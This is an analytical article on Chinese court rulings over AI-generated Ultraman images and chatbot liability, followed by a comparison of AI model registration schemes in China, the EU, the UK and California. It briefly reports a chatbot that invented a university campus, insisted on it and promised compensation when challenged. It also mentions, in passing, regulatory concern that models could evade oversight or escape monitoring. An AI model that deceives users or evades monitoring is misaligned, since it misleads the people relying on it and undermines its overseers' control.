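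The court found that the operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the work. It presumed that the operator had had access to the pictures because Ultraman is famous and easy to find on video sites. This part of its reasoning fits a developer better than a reseller, because access explains why a model can draw Ultraman only if the party with access also trained the model. Here, the supplier or someone further up the supply chain had trained it.

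On damages, the court asked whether the operator had taken reasonable care and found three failures:

- the site had no way for rights holders to complain;
- it did not warn users against infringing other people's intellectual property;
- it did not mark its pictures as AI-generated.

The court used breaches of administrative duties in the interim measures and the deep synthesis provisions as evidence of carelessness towards a private company. It justified this for the labelling duty by reasoning that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public.

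The court awarded the claimant 10,000 yuan, including expenses, out of the 300,000 it had asked for. The award happens to equal the lowest fine for failing to file an algorithm. Beijing East IP reports that the court took into account the character's fame, the limited reach of the infringement and the filters the operator added after the lawsuit began. The court also warned against overburdening a young industry.

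The order to stop was more demanding. The operator had already blocked some keywords, but other words still produced images of Ultraman during the trial. It now had to prevent images substantially similar to Ultraman. In their commentaries, KWM describes the order as covering any Ultraman-related prompt, while Beijing East IP describes it as covering prompts in normal use. The second reading is more realistic for a firm that can filter prompts and outputs but can't change the model.

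The claimant also wanted the Ultraman pictures deleted from the training data. The court refused because the operator had not done any model training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken the Warrior of Light* (2024) notes that a third-party provider had supplied the disputed images. That provider was not a defendant, so it could keep offering the same model to other websites, and the licence holder would have to sue or notify each website separately.

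### Hangzhou: the platform for add-on models

The same Shanghai company brought the second case against a different kind of business (CMS, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*). The defendant ran a platform for making and sharing LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models, which are small add-ons that steer a large image model towards one style or character.

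A user uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train an add-on for a base model chosen from the platform's selection. Other users could use the add-on with their own prompts to reliably generate images of Ultraman. The platform showed Ultraman pictures and add-ons on its home page, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

The platform said it had only integrated open-source models written by others, and that its users had supplied the pictures. It claimed "safe harbour" protection, which spares an internet platform from liability for users' material if it acts once a rights holder notifies it.

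On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected that defence but did not treat the platform as the infringer. Users had chosen the training pictures and decided what to publish, so the platform had no general duty to check everything in advance. The court held it liable for helping them because it should have known what they were doing. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* gives the reasons for that finding. Ultraman was famous and the copies were on the home page. The platform earned money from memberships and rewarded users who published models. The output of an ordinary image generator is fairly random, but an add-on made the result predictable, so the platform could foresee the infringement and intervene.

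The court also compared the platform with the suppliers of its underlying open-source models, which provide a general algorithm. The platform had adapted that algorithm to a specific use, dealt with end users and profited directly from what they made, so it had to know more about the content and take more care. This is the clearest judicial explanation so far of why responsibility falls on companies close to the user, and it matches how the deep synthesis provisions assign content review.

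The platform had announced in its terms of service that it would not review user uploads. After it was sued, it blocked the material and began reviewing uploads for intellectual property. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. It awarded 30,000 yuan, again out of 300,000 claimed, and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, but not all user uploads.

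The licence holder appealed, arguing that the platform had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. Hogan Lovells note that this court viewed the late countermeasures more favourably, as a sign that the business model was not meant to disrupt competition or gain an unfair advantage. The two readings concern different questions, since a firm can be careless about copyright without competing unfairly. Still, they give platforms mixed guidance on whether to clean up after a complaint.

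| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Website that called a supplier's image model | Platform where users trained and shared add-ons |
| Who supplied the training pictures | Somebody other than the website | Users, for the add-ons |
| Type of liability | Infringed directly | Contributed to users' infringement |
| Main failure of care | No complaint channel, warning or label | Ignored obvious copies that it promoted and profited from |
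| Award | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
| Order | Stop generating similar pictures | Delete infringing pictures and add-ons |

The Guangzhou operator did less to cause the infringement than the Hangzhou platform, but its legal position was worse. It was a direct infringer because there was no user upload to which it could attribute the infringement.

### Care that was good enough

Later courts have excused firms that could show ordinary precautions. On 3 November 2025, a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district ruled on an add-on that generated images of Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. The court held the user who had trained and sold the add-on liable, but not the platform, because the platform had a complaint mechanism and terms protecting intellectual property, and there was no evidence that it was at fault, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*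 (2026). The technology was the same as in the Hangzhou case, but the platform's conduct differed, and perhaps the prominence of the copies did too.

The second case concerned text rather than images. In June 2025 a user seeking admissions advice asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the claim, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and finally suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

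The court dismissed the claim. A chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. The company had used the industry's common techniques for improving accuracy and had reminded users that answers might be wrong, which was enough to meet its duty of care (CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026)). Neither side appealed (Liang, *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*). This company had developed its own model, so the case did not involve a separate supplier.

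These results depend heavily on how serious the harm is. A wrong campus address did the user little harm, but if a chatbot invented a criminal record for a named person, a court might require its provider to do more than use common techniques and display a reminder.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), which gives lower courts national guidance in 24 points. Zhao observes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes in AI cases before then.

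Under point 3, a claimant must show that the defendant was at fault unless a statute imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. The distinction matters most for AI built into physical products. 孙 (2026) explains in *规则转译* that a self-driving car falls under product liability because it can injure people directly, while generative AI mainly produces information.

When judging fault, courts must weigh how the AI is used, how autonomous and transparent it is, how large the risk is, and what developers and providers did to reduce that risk, given what was technically possible. They must also consider whether the user could foresee and control the harm.

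Point 7 applies this to chatbots that damage someone's reputation or privacy. The provider becomes liable if the injured person notifies it and it fails to act promptly, for example by stopping the output. The notice must include the sender's true identity and preliminary evidence. If a user deliberately provoked the output, the user is liable, and the provider is also liable only if it ignores a notice. Zhou Jiahai, an official of the court, explained the rule in CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), saying that providers can't foresee every prompt and that there is too much output for them to check each item for infringement in advance.

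The CAC's rules are stricter about illegal content, since the deep synthesis provisions require a provider to review both inputs and outputs. A company that responds quickly to a notice can therefore owe the injured person nothing for an answer that still breaches its duties to the regulator.

Notice is not always necessary for liability. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜, 2026) reports that when the court's adjudication committee debated the draft, its members insisted that companies could not take the profits and escape liability. The committee did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider liable together with the user if it knew or should have known of the user's infringement and did nothing. The Hangzhou platform is an obvious candidate for this liability because it had Ultraman on its home page.

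The notice rule works less well along a supply chain. If Qwen generates the same false accusation in fifty companion apps, the victim may have to find and notify all fifty studios, none of which can change the model. Under the opinion, courts could improve on this by treating Alibaba as a provider too.

For copyright, the court chose a more flexible approach. A defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that a machine made the picture, and liability should match each party's control and duty of care. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) lists the factors, which include the business model, each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, the precautions taken and the profit. The training data factor would favour the Guangzhou operator, but its lack of precautions would count against it. Opinions differed too much for the court to decide whether AI output can be protected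 by copyright, or whether a developer may train on copyrighted works without permission.

### Whether a filing helps in court

No account of the two Ultraman judgments mentions whether the defendant had filed, or treats filing as a defence. This is unsurprising, because a firm files to satisfy the state, and official acceptance of a filing can't waive a third party's rights. Meeting the technical standard would also be a weak defence, because a model can fail one test question in ten and still pass.

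A large-model filing could be decent evidence of care, because the assessment includes questions on intellectual property, reputation and privacy. A developer could show a court its assessment results, its filters and its record of updating them, all of which fit the "measures taken" in point 3. An ordinary algorithm filing would be much weaker evidence, since officials mostly check that it is complete.

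The same papers can also be used as evidence against a company. If a developer told the CAC that it had a complaint channel and its website has none, the filing records a promise it didn't keep. If its tests showed that the model copies cartoon characters, it can't easily claim it was unaware of the risk. Claimants would first have to obtain the report, which the CAC does not publish.

A missing filing might likewise be evidence of fault. The Guangzhou court inferred fault from missing labels and complaint channels, but it linked labels to the interests of copyright owners. A claimant would need to show a similar link for filing, perhaps by arguing that the skipped assessment would have exposed the problem. Without that link, the failure to file remains a matter between the firm and the regulator.

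### Reaching the supplier

Neither Ultraman judgment applied to the firm that had trained the base model. Hogan Lovells note that the Hangzhou court did not divide liability between the platform and others involved, such as the developer, users and training data providers.

The 2026 opinion makes it easier to bring a claim against a developer. The copyright owner must show that the AI produced the picture and that the picture is substantially similar to the original. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that only the developer can obtain this evidence. Developers that have completed the large-model filing should already have most of it, because the standard requires records of every data source.

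Open-source developers have more protection. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a party that supplies a code module free under an open-source licence can escape liability if it has publicly explained the module's functions and security risks. In other open-source cases, courts should consider the licence, the safety measures and the disclosures, and reduce liability where appropriate. It is uncertain whether model weights count as a "code module". If they do, a firm that builds on DeepSeek's free model may be the only defendant, and unable to explain how the base model was trained.

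The registry can help a claimant identify the supplier to sue, though its designers probably did not plan this. In 2023, visitors to a site like Tab had no easy way to find out who supplied its model. Apps now have to display the name and number of the filed model they use, and Apple collects the supplier's authorisation. With the model's name, a copyright owner could sue Alibaba and the app's developer together and let the court decide which of them had control.

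## What the Chinese record suggests for registration schemes elsewhere

Many governments now keep registers of algorithms, but few cover private companies. Pi and colleagues list examples in France, Germany, the Netherlands and several American cities, and note that Canada announced its first federal register in November 2025. Europe still had no register of private-sector AI when they finished their study in December 2025. Most of the evidence on what happens when companies have to file therefore comes from China.

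American interest in registering AI models goes back at least to July 2023, when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that the public could not see who was responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI. They wanted to start by gathering basic information through a simple registration process. Hadfield later worked with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues on a detailed design in *AI Model Registries* (2024).

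### Four other schemes

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) covers tools that public bodies use themselves. It was voluntary when it began in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. A department must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. Each record has a short overview and a longer section on how the tool works and its effects, and anyone can search both online. No outside body checks the records, and a department that fails to publish one faces no formal penalty.

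The repository grew from fewer than ten records in 2022 to roughly eighty by 2025, according to Pi and colleagues. Without knowing how many tools departments use, one can't tell whether eighty is most of them or a small part.

One of the older entries shows how a record can become outdated. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police recorded a tool that helps officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The entry describes the data behind the tool and lists 46 risk factors, far more than a Chinese entry would reveal. The police promised to provide an impact assessment before they deployed the tool, but by 2025 it had still not appeared and nobody had updated the entry. The project was on hold, which Pi and colleagues could learn only from other sources.

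One of two separate duties in the European Union's AI Act concerns high-risk systems. The act defines these mainly by their use, so a program that screens job applicants will usually count whatever model it runs on. Under Article 49, the provider must register such a system in an EU database before putting it on the market, and public bodies must register their use of one. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a contact directory, since the act's safety requirements are in other articles. There is little experience to judge the database by. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a later regulation revised the schedule for several of them, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

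The act's other duty falls on developers of general-purpose models, which other firms build on. Article 53 requires developers to give those firms documentation on what the model can and can't do. Developers must also notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the Commission publishes a list of models in this category.

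California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish documents about their "frontier models" but doesn't create a registry. The act defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When a developer releases one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the act will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

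McKernon and colleagues want each national government to run a registry of frontier models. As an example, they suggest that a developer should register any model that meets one of four conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words);
- it uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time while running;
- its training took at least 10²³ operations and it was built on data from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes work in such a field easier.

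The developer would report details including the model's size, training data, security measures and test results, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year, but would not have to pass a test.

| Scheme | What it records | Who files | Trigger | What the public sees | Who verifies | Failure to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Algorithms and generative AI services | Service providers and technical supporters | The public-opinion test, which officials read broadly | Name, company, product, main use and number | Officials, who also test models in the large-model filing | Small fine, suspension, removal from app stores |
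| UK, ATRS | Tools that public bodies use | The body using the tool | Influence on decisions about the public, or direct contact with it | Most of the record | Nobody outside the body | No formal penalty |
| EU, high-risk systems | AI systems | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | A sensitive use, such as hiring | Most entries, except those for policing, migration and borders | Usually the provider before launch, and authorities afterwards | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
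| EU, general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk | Developers | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | A list of the models | The Commission's AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier models, though not in a registry | Developers, on their own websites | More than 10²⁶ operations | Release reports and safety frameworks | No routine check by the state | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
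| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | Frontier models | Developers | Any of four thresholds | A searchable list with identifiers | A government agency; customers check that a model is registered | Fine based on turnover, and lost sales |

### A number that other firms can cite

China's filing number has proved more useful than the short public entry it belongs to. Apps display their model's number, Apple checks it against the registry, and an injured party can use it to find the supplier. McKernon and colleagues independently propose a very similar system, in which every registered model would get a unique identifier and a visible mark, like the padlock a browser shows for a secure website.

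The EU has a partial equivalent. A public body that registers its use of a high-risk system must link to the provider's entry, which connects the user to the system but not to the underlying model. California's act provides no identifier, so a firm that builds on a frontier model can refer to it only by the name its developer gave it.

China's filing number identifies a service but not the model version, a serious flaw that other registries could avoid. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, still carries a number that apparently dates from 2023. McKernon and colleagues would register models in families and record every version by name. A version would need a complete new submission if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20 per cent in size, compute or training data. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a version that took 2.2 × 10²⁶ would only need its name added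 to the entry, but one that took 2.5 × 10²⁶ would need a complete new submission. A model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family, so a 2026 version of Qwen could not share an entry from 2023.

The 20 per cent figure is fairly arbitrary, and a developer can make a model much more capable with better training methods alone. The proposal partly covers this by also requiring a new submission when a version scores much higher on a test of a dangerous ability, but it acknowledges that reliable tests of this kind did not exist in 2024.

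### Separate forms, and a duty to share information

China gives model suppliers and service providers separate self-assessment templates, so a supplier doesn't have to describe how it moderates conversations it never sees. The British standard uses one template for everything from chatbots to simple rule-based classifiers, which make up about a tenth of its records. A single form makes records easier to compare and is probably enough when every filer is a public body describing a tool it uses. It would work poorly for a supply chain, because the firm that offers the product and the firm that holds the training data know different things.

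Under the Chinese forms, a provider still has no legal right to information from its supplier about the training data. The EU's approach is clearly better here. Under Article 53, a supplier's documentation for downstream firms must include the type and origin of the training data, where applicable. A downstream firm that gets no documentation can complain to the AI Office.

This duty doesn't cover free, open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, so a firm in Lisbon that downloads a small open-weight model may know as little about its training as a firm in Guangzhou does. But a Chinese-style registry could easily adopt the main idea. The supplier could file its technical description once, and each client could cite the supplier's filing number instead of describing a model it didn't train.

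### How much to publish

Chinese companies submit a great deal of information to officials, but the public sees very little of it, whereas British departments publish nearly everything they record. Publication didn't make the police complete their entry for the domestic abuse tool, but it let researchers notice that the impact assessment was missing. If a Chinese company left a similar gap in its self-assessment, officials might order the company to fill it, but the public wouldn't find out.

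A government can publish its own records more easily than a company's, because public bodies such as police forces have no competitors. Even so, during the British scheme's pilot, only the short overview was public, and the longer section was available on request. McKernon and colleagues propose keeping most of a company's submission confidential, partly because details of training methods could help someone build a dangerous model.

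None of these schemes has adopted an easy compromise for company filings. The regulator could publish a list of the documents it holds for each model, with the date of the last update, and keep the contents secret. Everyone could then see when a risk assessment was overdue, though somebody would still have to act on it. According to Pi and colleagues, a House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register needs regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

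### Checks by customers and by officials

App stores have made China's filing duty hard to ignore, even though they check paperwork and not how a product behaves. McKernon and colleagues would give a similar job to business customers such as phone makers, search engines and software firms, which would have to verify that the models they use are registered or face fines. They compare this with requiring banks to check their customers' identity and pharmacies to check a doctor's licence. They prefer it to relying on inspectors, whose reach depends on the public budget. The EU already has a narrow version in Article 26, which forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that should be in the database but isn't.

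A customer can only make this check if it knows which models have to register. This is simple in China, where practically every generative AI product for the public needs a number and an app without one is suspect. Under the proposed registry, most models would be too small to qualify. To tell whether an unregistered model should have been registered, a customer would have to know how much compute went into it, which AI laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand a guarantee in their contracts. A phone maker can do that, but a six-person studio may have to accept the supplier's terms. Requiring developers to file a one-line declaration for models below the threshold would help.

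China's broad trigger brings in about 50 large-model filings a month, and officials probably cannot check them all properly. A register of frontier models alone would receive far fewer submissions, so a small expert team could read each one carefully. McKernon and colleagues want civil servants to do this work because outsourcing it would delay the growth of expertise inside government.

They would not give that team the power to approve or reject models. They thought AI safety tests were too immature in 2024 to justify binding standards, and that officials would have been enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood. The weaknesses in the pass marks of China's national standard partly support this worry.

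### Compute as a trigger

The schemes use different criteria for who must file. China mainly considers whether a service reaches the public. The EU's high-risk list is based on what a system is for, while the EU's rule for large models, California's act and the proposed registry all depend heavily on compute. A compute threshold is attractive because it is a number the developer knows before release, and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. It also exempts small firms like the thousands that fill China's registry.

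DeepSeek is a good illustration of what a compute threshold can miss. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as follows:

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

The December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek's V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 was also well below the proposed registry's limits for data and parameters, so only the special rule for dangerous fields might have applied to it. Yet V3 was the base for the model that made DeepSeek famous a month later. China's registry listed DeepSeek by then, though nothing in the entry singled it out.

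McKernon and colleagues warned that more efficient algorithms would make future models more capable with the same amount of compute, so governments would have to keep revising their compute thresholds.

Figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggest that this has happened faster than the laws have changed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gives data on how its models have improved since 2023. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN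 (2026) took this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must then produce a general safety framework if its revenue is high enough. But the act requires a release report only for models above that threshold. Somewhat oddly, a developer could therefore be fully subject to the law and still release most of its models without a report.

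Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the same figure as in the EU. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes its training is more efficient, IT之家 reports.

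David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he adds that this is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the comparison, since some models at or near the frontier evidently used less than ten times the proposed threshold. His objection about smaller developers is more serious, but a revenue test can deal with much of it. California already limits its heaviest duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, though a small start-up with an unusually capable model would escape those duties.

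Compute also has no obvious replacement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan replied that loss does not measure what those later stages add. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A register based on loss would therefore have ranked GPT-4.5 above the more capable o3.

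Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do with measures of whether it can escape monitoring and how much AI is contributing to building its successors. These tests come closest to measuring the actual risk, but they take time and expertise, and a developer that tests its model badly might conclude in good faith that it doesn't need to register.

A compute threshold is still useful if regulators can also cover models below it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can add a smaller model to the systemic-risk list on other grounds, including its number of users. China's newer rule on companion chatbots also uses the number of users as a criterion. A general registry could require a basic filing for any widely used model and a more detailed one for models above a compute or capability threshold. This would have brought DeepSeek into the registry early without giving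 officials more test results than they could review.

### Models that stay inside the developer

For the most dangerous models, the largest gap in the Chinese scheme is that it exempts internal use, however capable the model. Powerful unreleased models exist in the United States. The charts Kaplan published include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model at the time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A registry limited to publicly released models would have had no entry for any of the three.

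The registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues has the same gap, which they defend on practical grounds. Early in development, nobody knows how much compute a model will use or what it will be able to do. Many versions are never released, so registering each one would create paperwork for little benefit. Release also exposes a model to many more people who may misuse it. But McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, if its developer loses control of it during testing or somebody steals its weights. Other industries register earlier, American drug companies before clinical trials begin and pesticide makers before they start manufacturing. In the long run, McKernon and colleagues think governments should also have information about AI models during development.

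Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. A model can therefore have large effects through the research it does inside the company before any customer uses it, which is a further reason not to wait until release to register it.

California goes furthest towards closing the gap. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries aren't public, and the duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's rule can also apply before release, because developers must notify the Commission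 as soon as they know a model will exceed the threshold. However, one of the act's recitals excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That exclusion might apply to a model that only does research for its developer.

A registry could narrow the gap with a two-stage filing. The developer would send a short notice when it starts using a powerful new model internally, then make the full submission before release. The notice would give the model's name, compute, security arrangements and a person responsible. These details would not be difficult to include in a form, and China's registry already collects most of them for public services.

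Enforcement would be much harder for internal models, because the most effective Chinese checks depend on a product being public. App stores can spot a missing number, and officials can try a chatbot. An internal model has no distributor, no users outside the company and no public page to display a number. Regulators would need another source of information, such as staff who report violations (whom SB 53 protects), the cloud companies that rent out computing power, or inspectors inside the laboratory. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams. But this access is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it, and a laboratory with something to hide would be the least likely to offer it.

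### A precedent or a warning

People who see China's registry as a practical precedent can point out that much of it works administratively. Thousands of organisations, many of them small, have managed to file, and regulators have reused the system for each new kind of service. Pi and colleagues call the registry "regulatory scaffolding", a term they take from Sheehan, and contrast it with the British register, whose scope and questions have hardly changed since it became mandatory. McKernon and colleagues think the early registration schemes in China, Europe and the United States could be a good foundation, though none yet gives governments enough information about what frontier models can do.

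The case against copying the registry starts with its purpose, which McKernon and colleagues themselves describe as mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion. The model tests deal mostly with political and social content, the rule for when a company must file is vague, and companies have no clear right of appeal. A government that adopted the whole system would give its officials a say in what chatbots may tell people about politics.

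Supporters can argue persuasively that a democratic country could adopt filing numbers and supplier templates without the content rules, because these forms have nothing to do with censorship. But the forms are useful only if companies comply, and that compliance may be harder to copy. Chinese companies often file just to be safe. If much of the registry's coverage comes from officials' wide discretion, a country that removes the discretion will need another way to get companies to file.

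Larger fines are one possible replacement. China's fines for a missing algorithm filing are negligible for a large company, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million under the EU's act. With penalties of that size, a regulator has less need to keep companies uncertain. But fines are slower than removal from a store, and a company can challenge them for years while its product stays on sale.

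Opponents also worry that a register will grow into something stricter. McKernon and colleagues insist that theirs is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could later support. China's experience makes the worry reasonable. The 2022 provisions allowed officials to refuse a filing only if papers were missing. Within about two years, developers of large models had to pass official tests before launch, even though nobody had amended those provisions. Written limits of this kind therefore give companies little protection unless they can go to court when officials exceed them.
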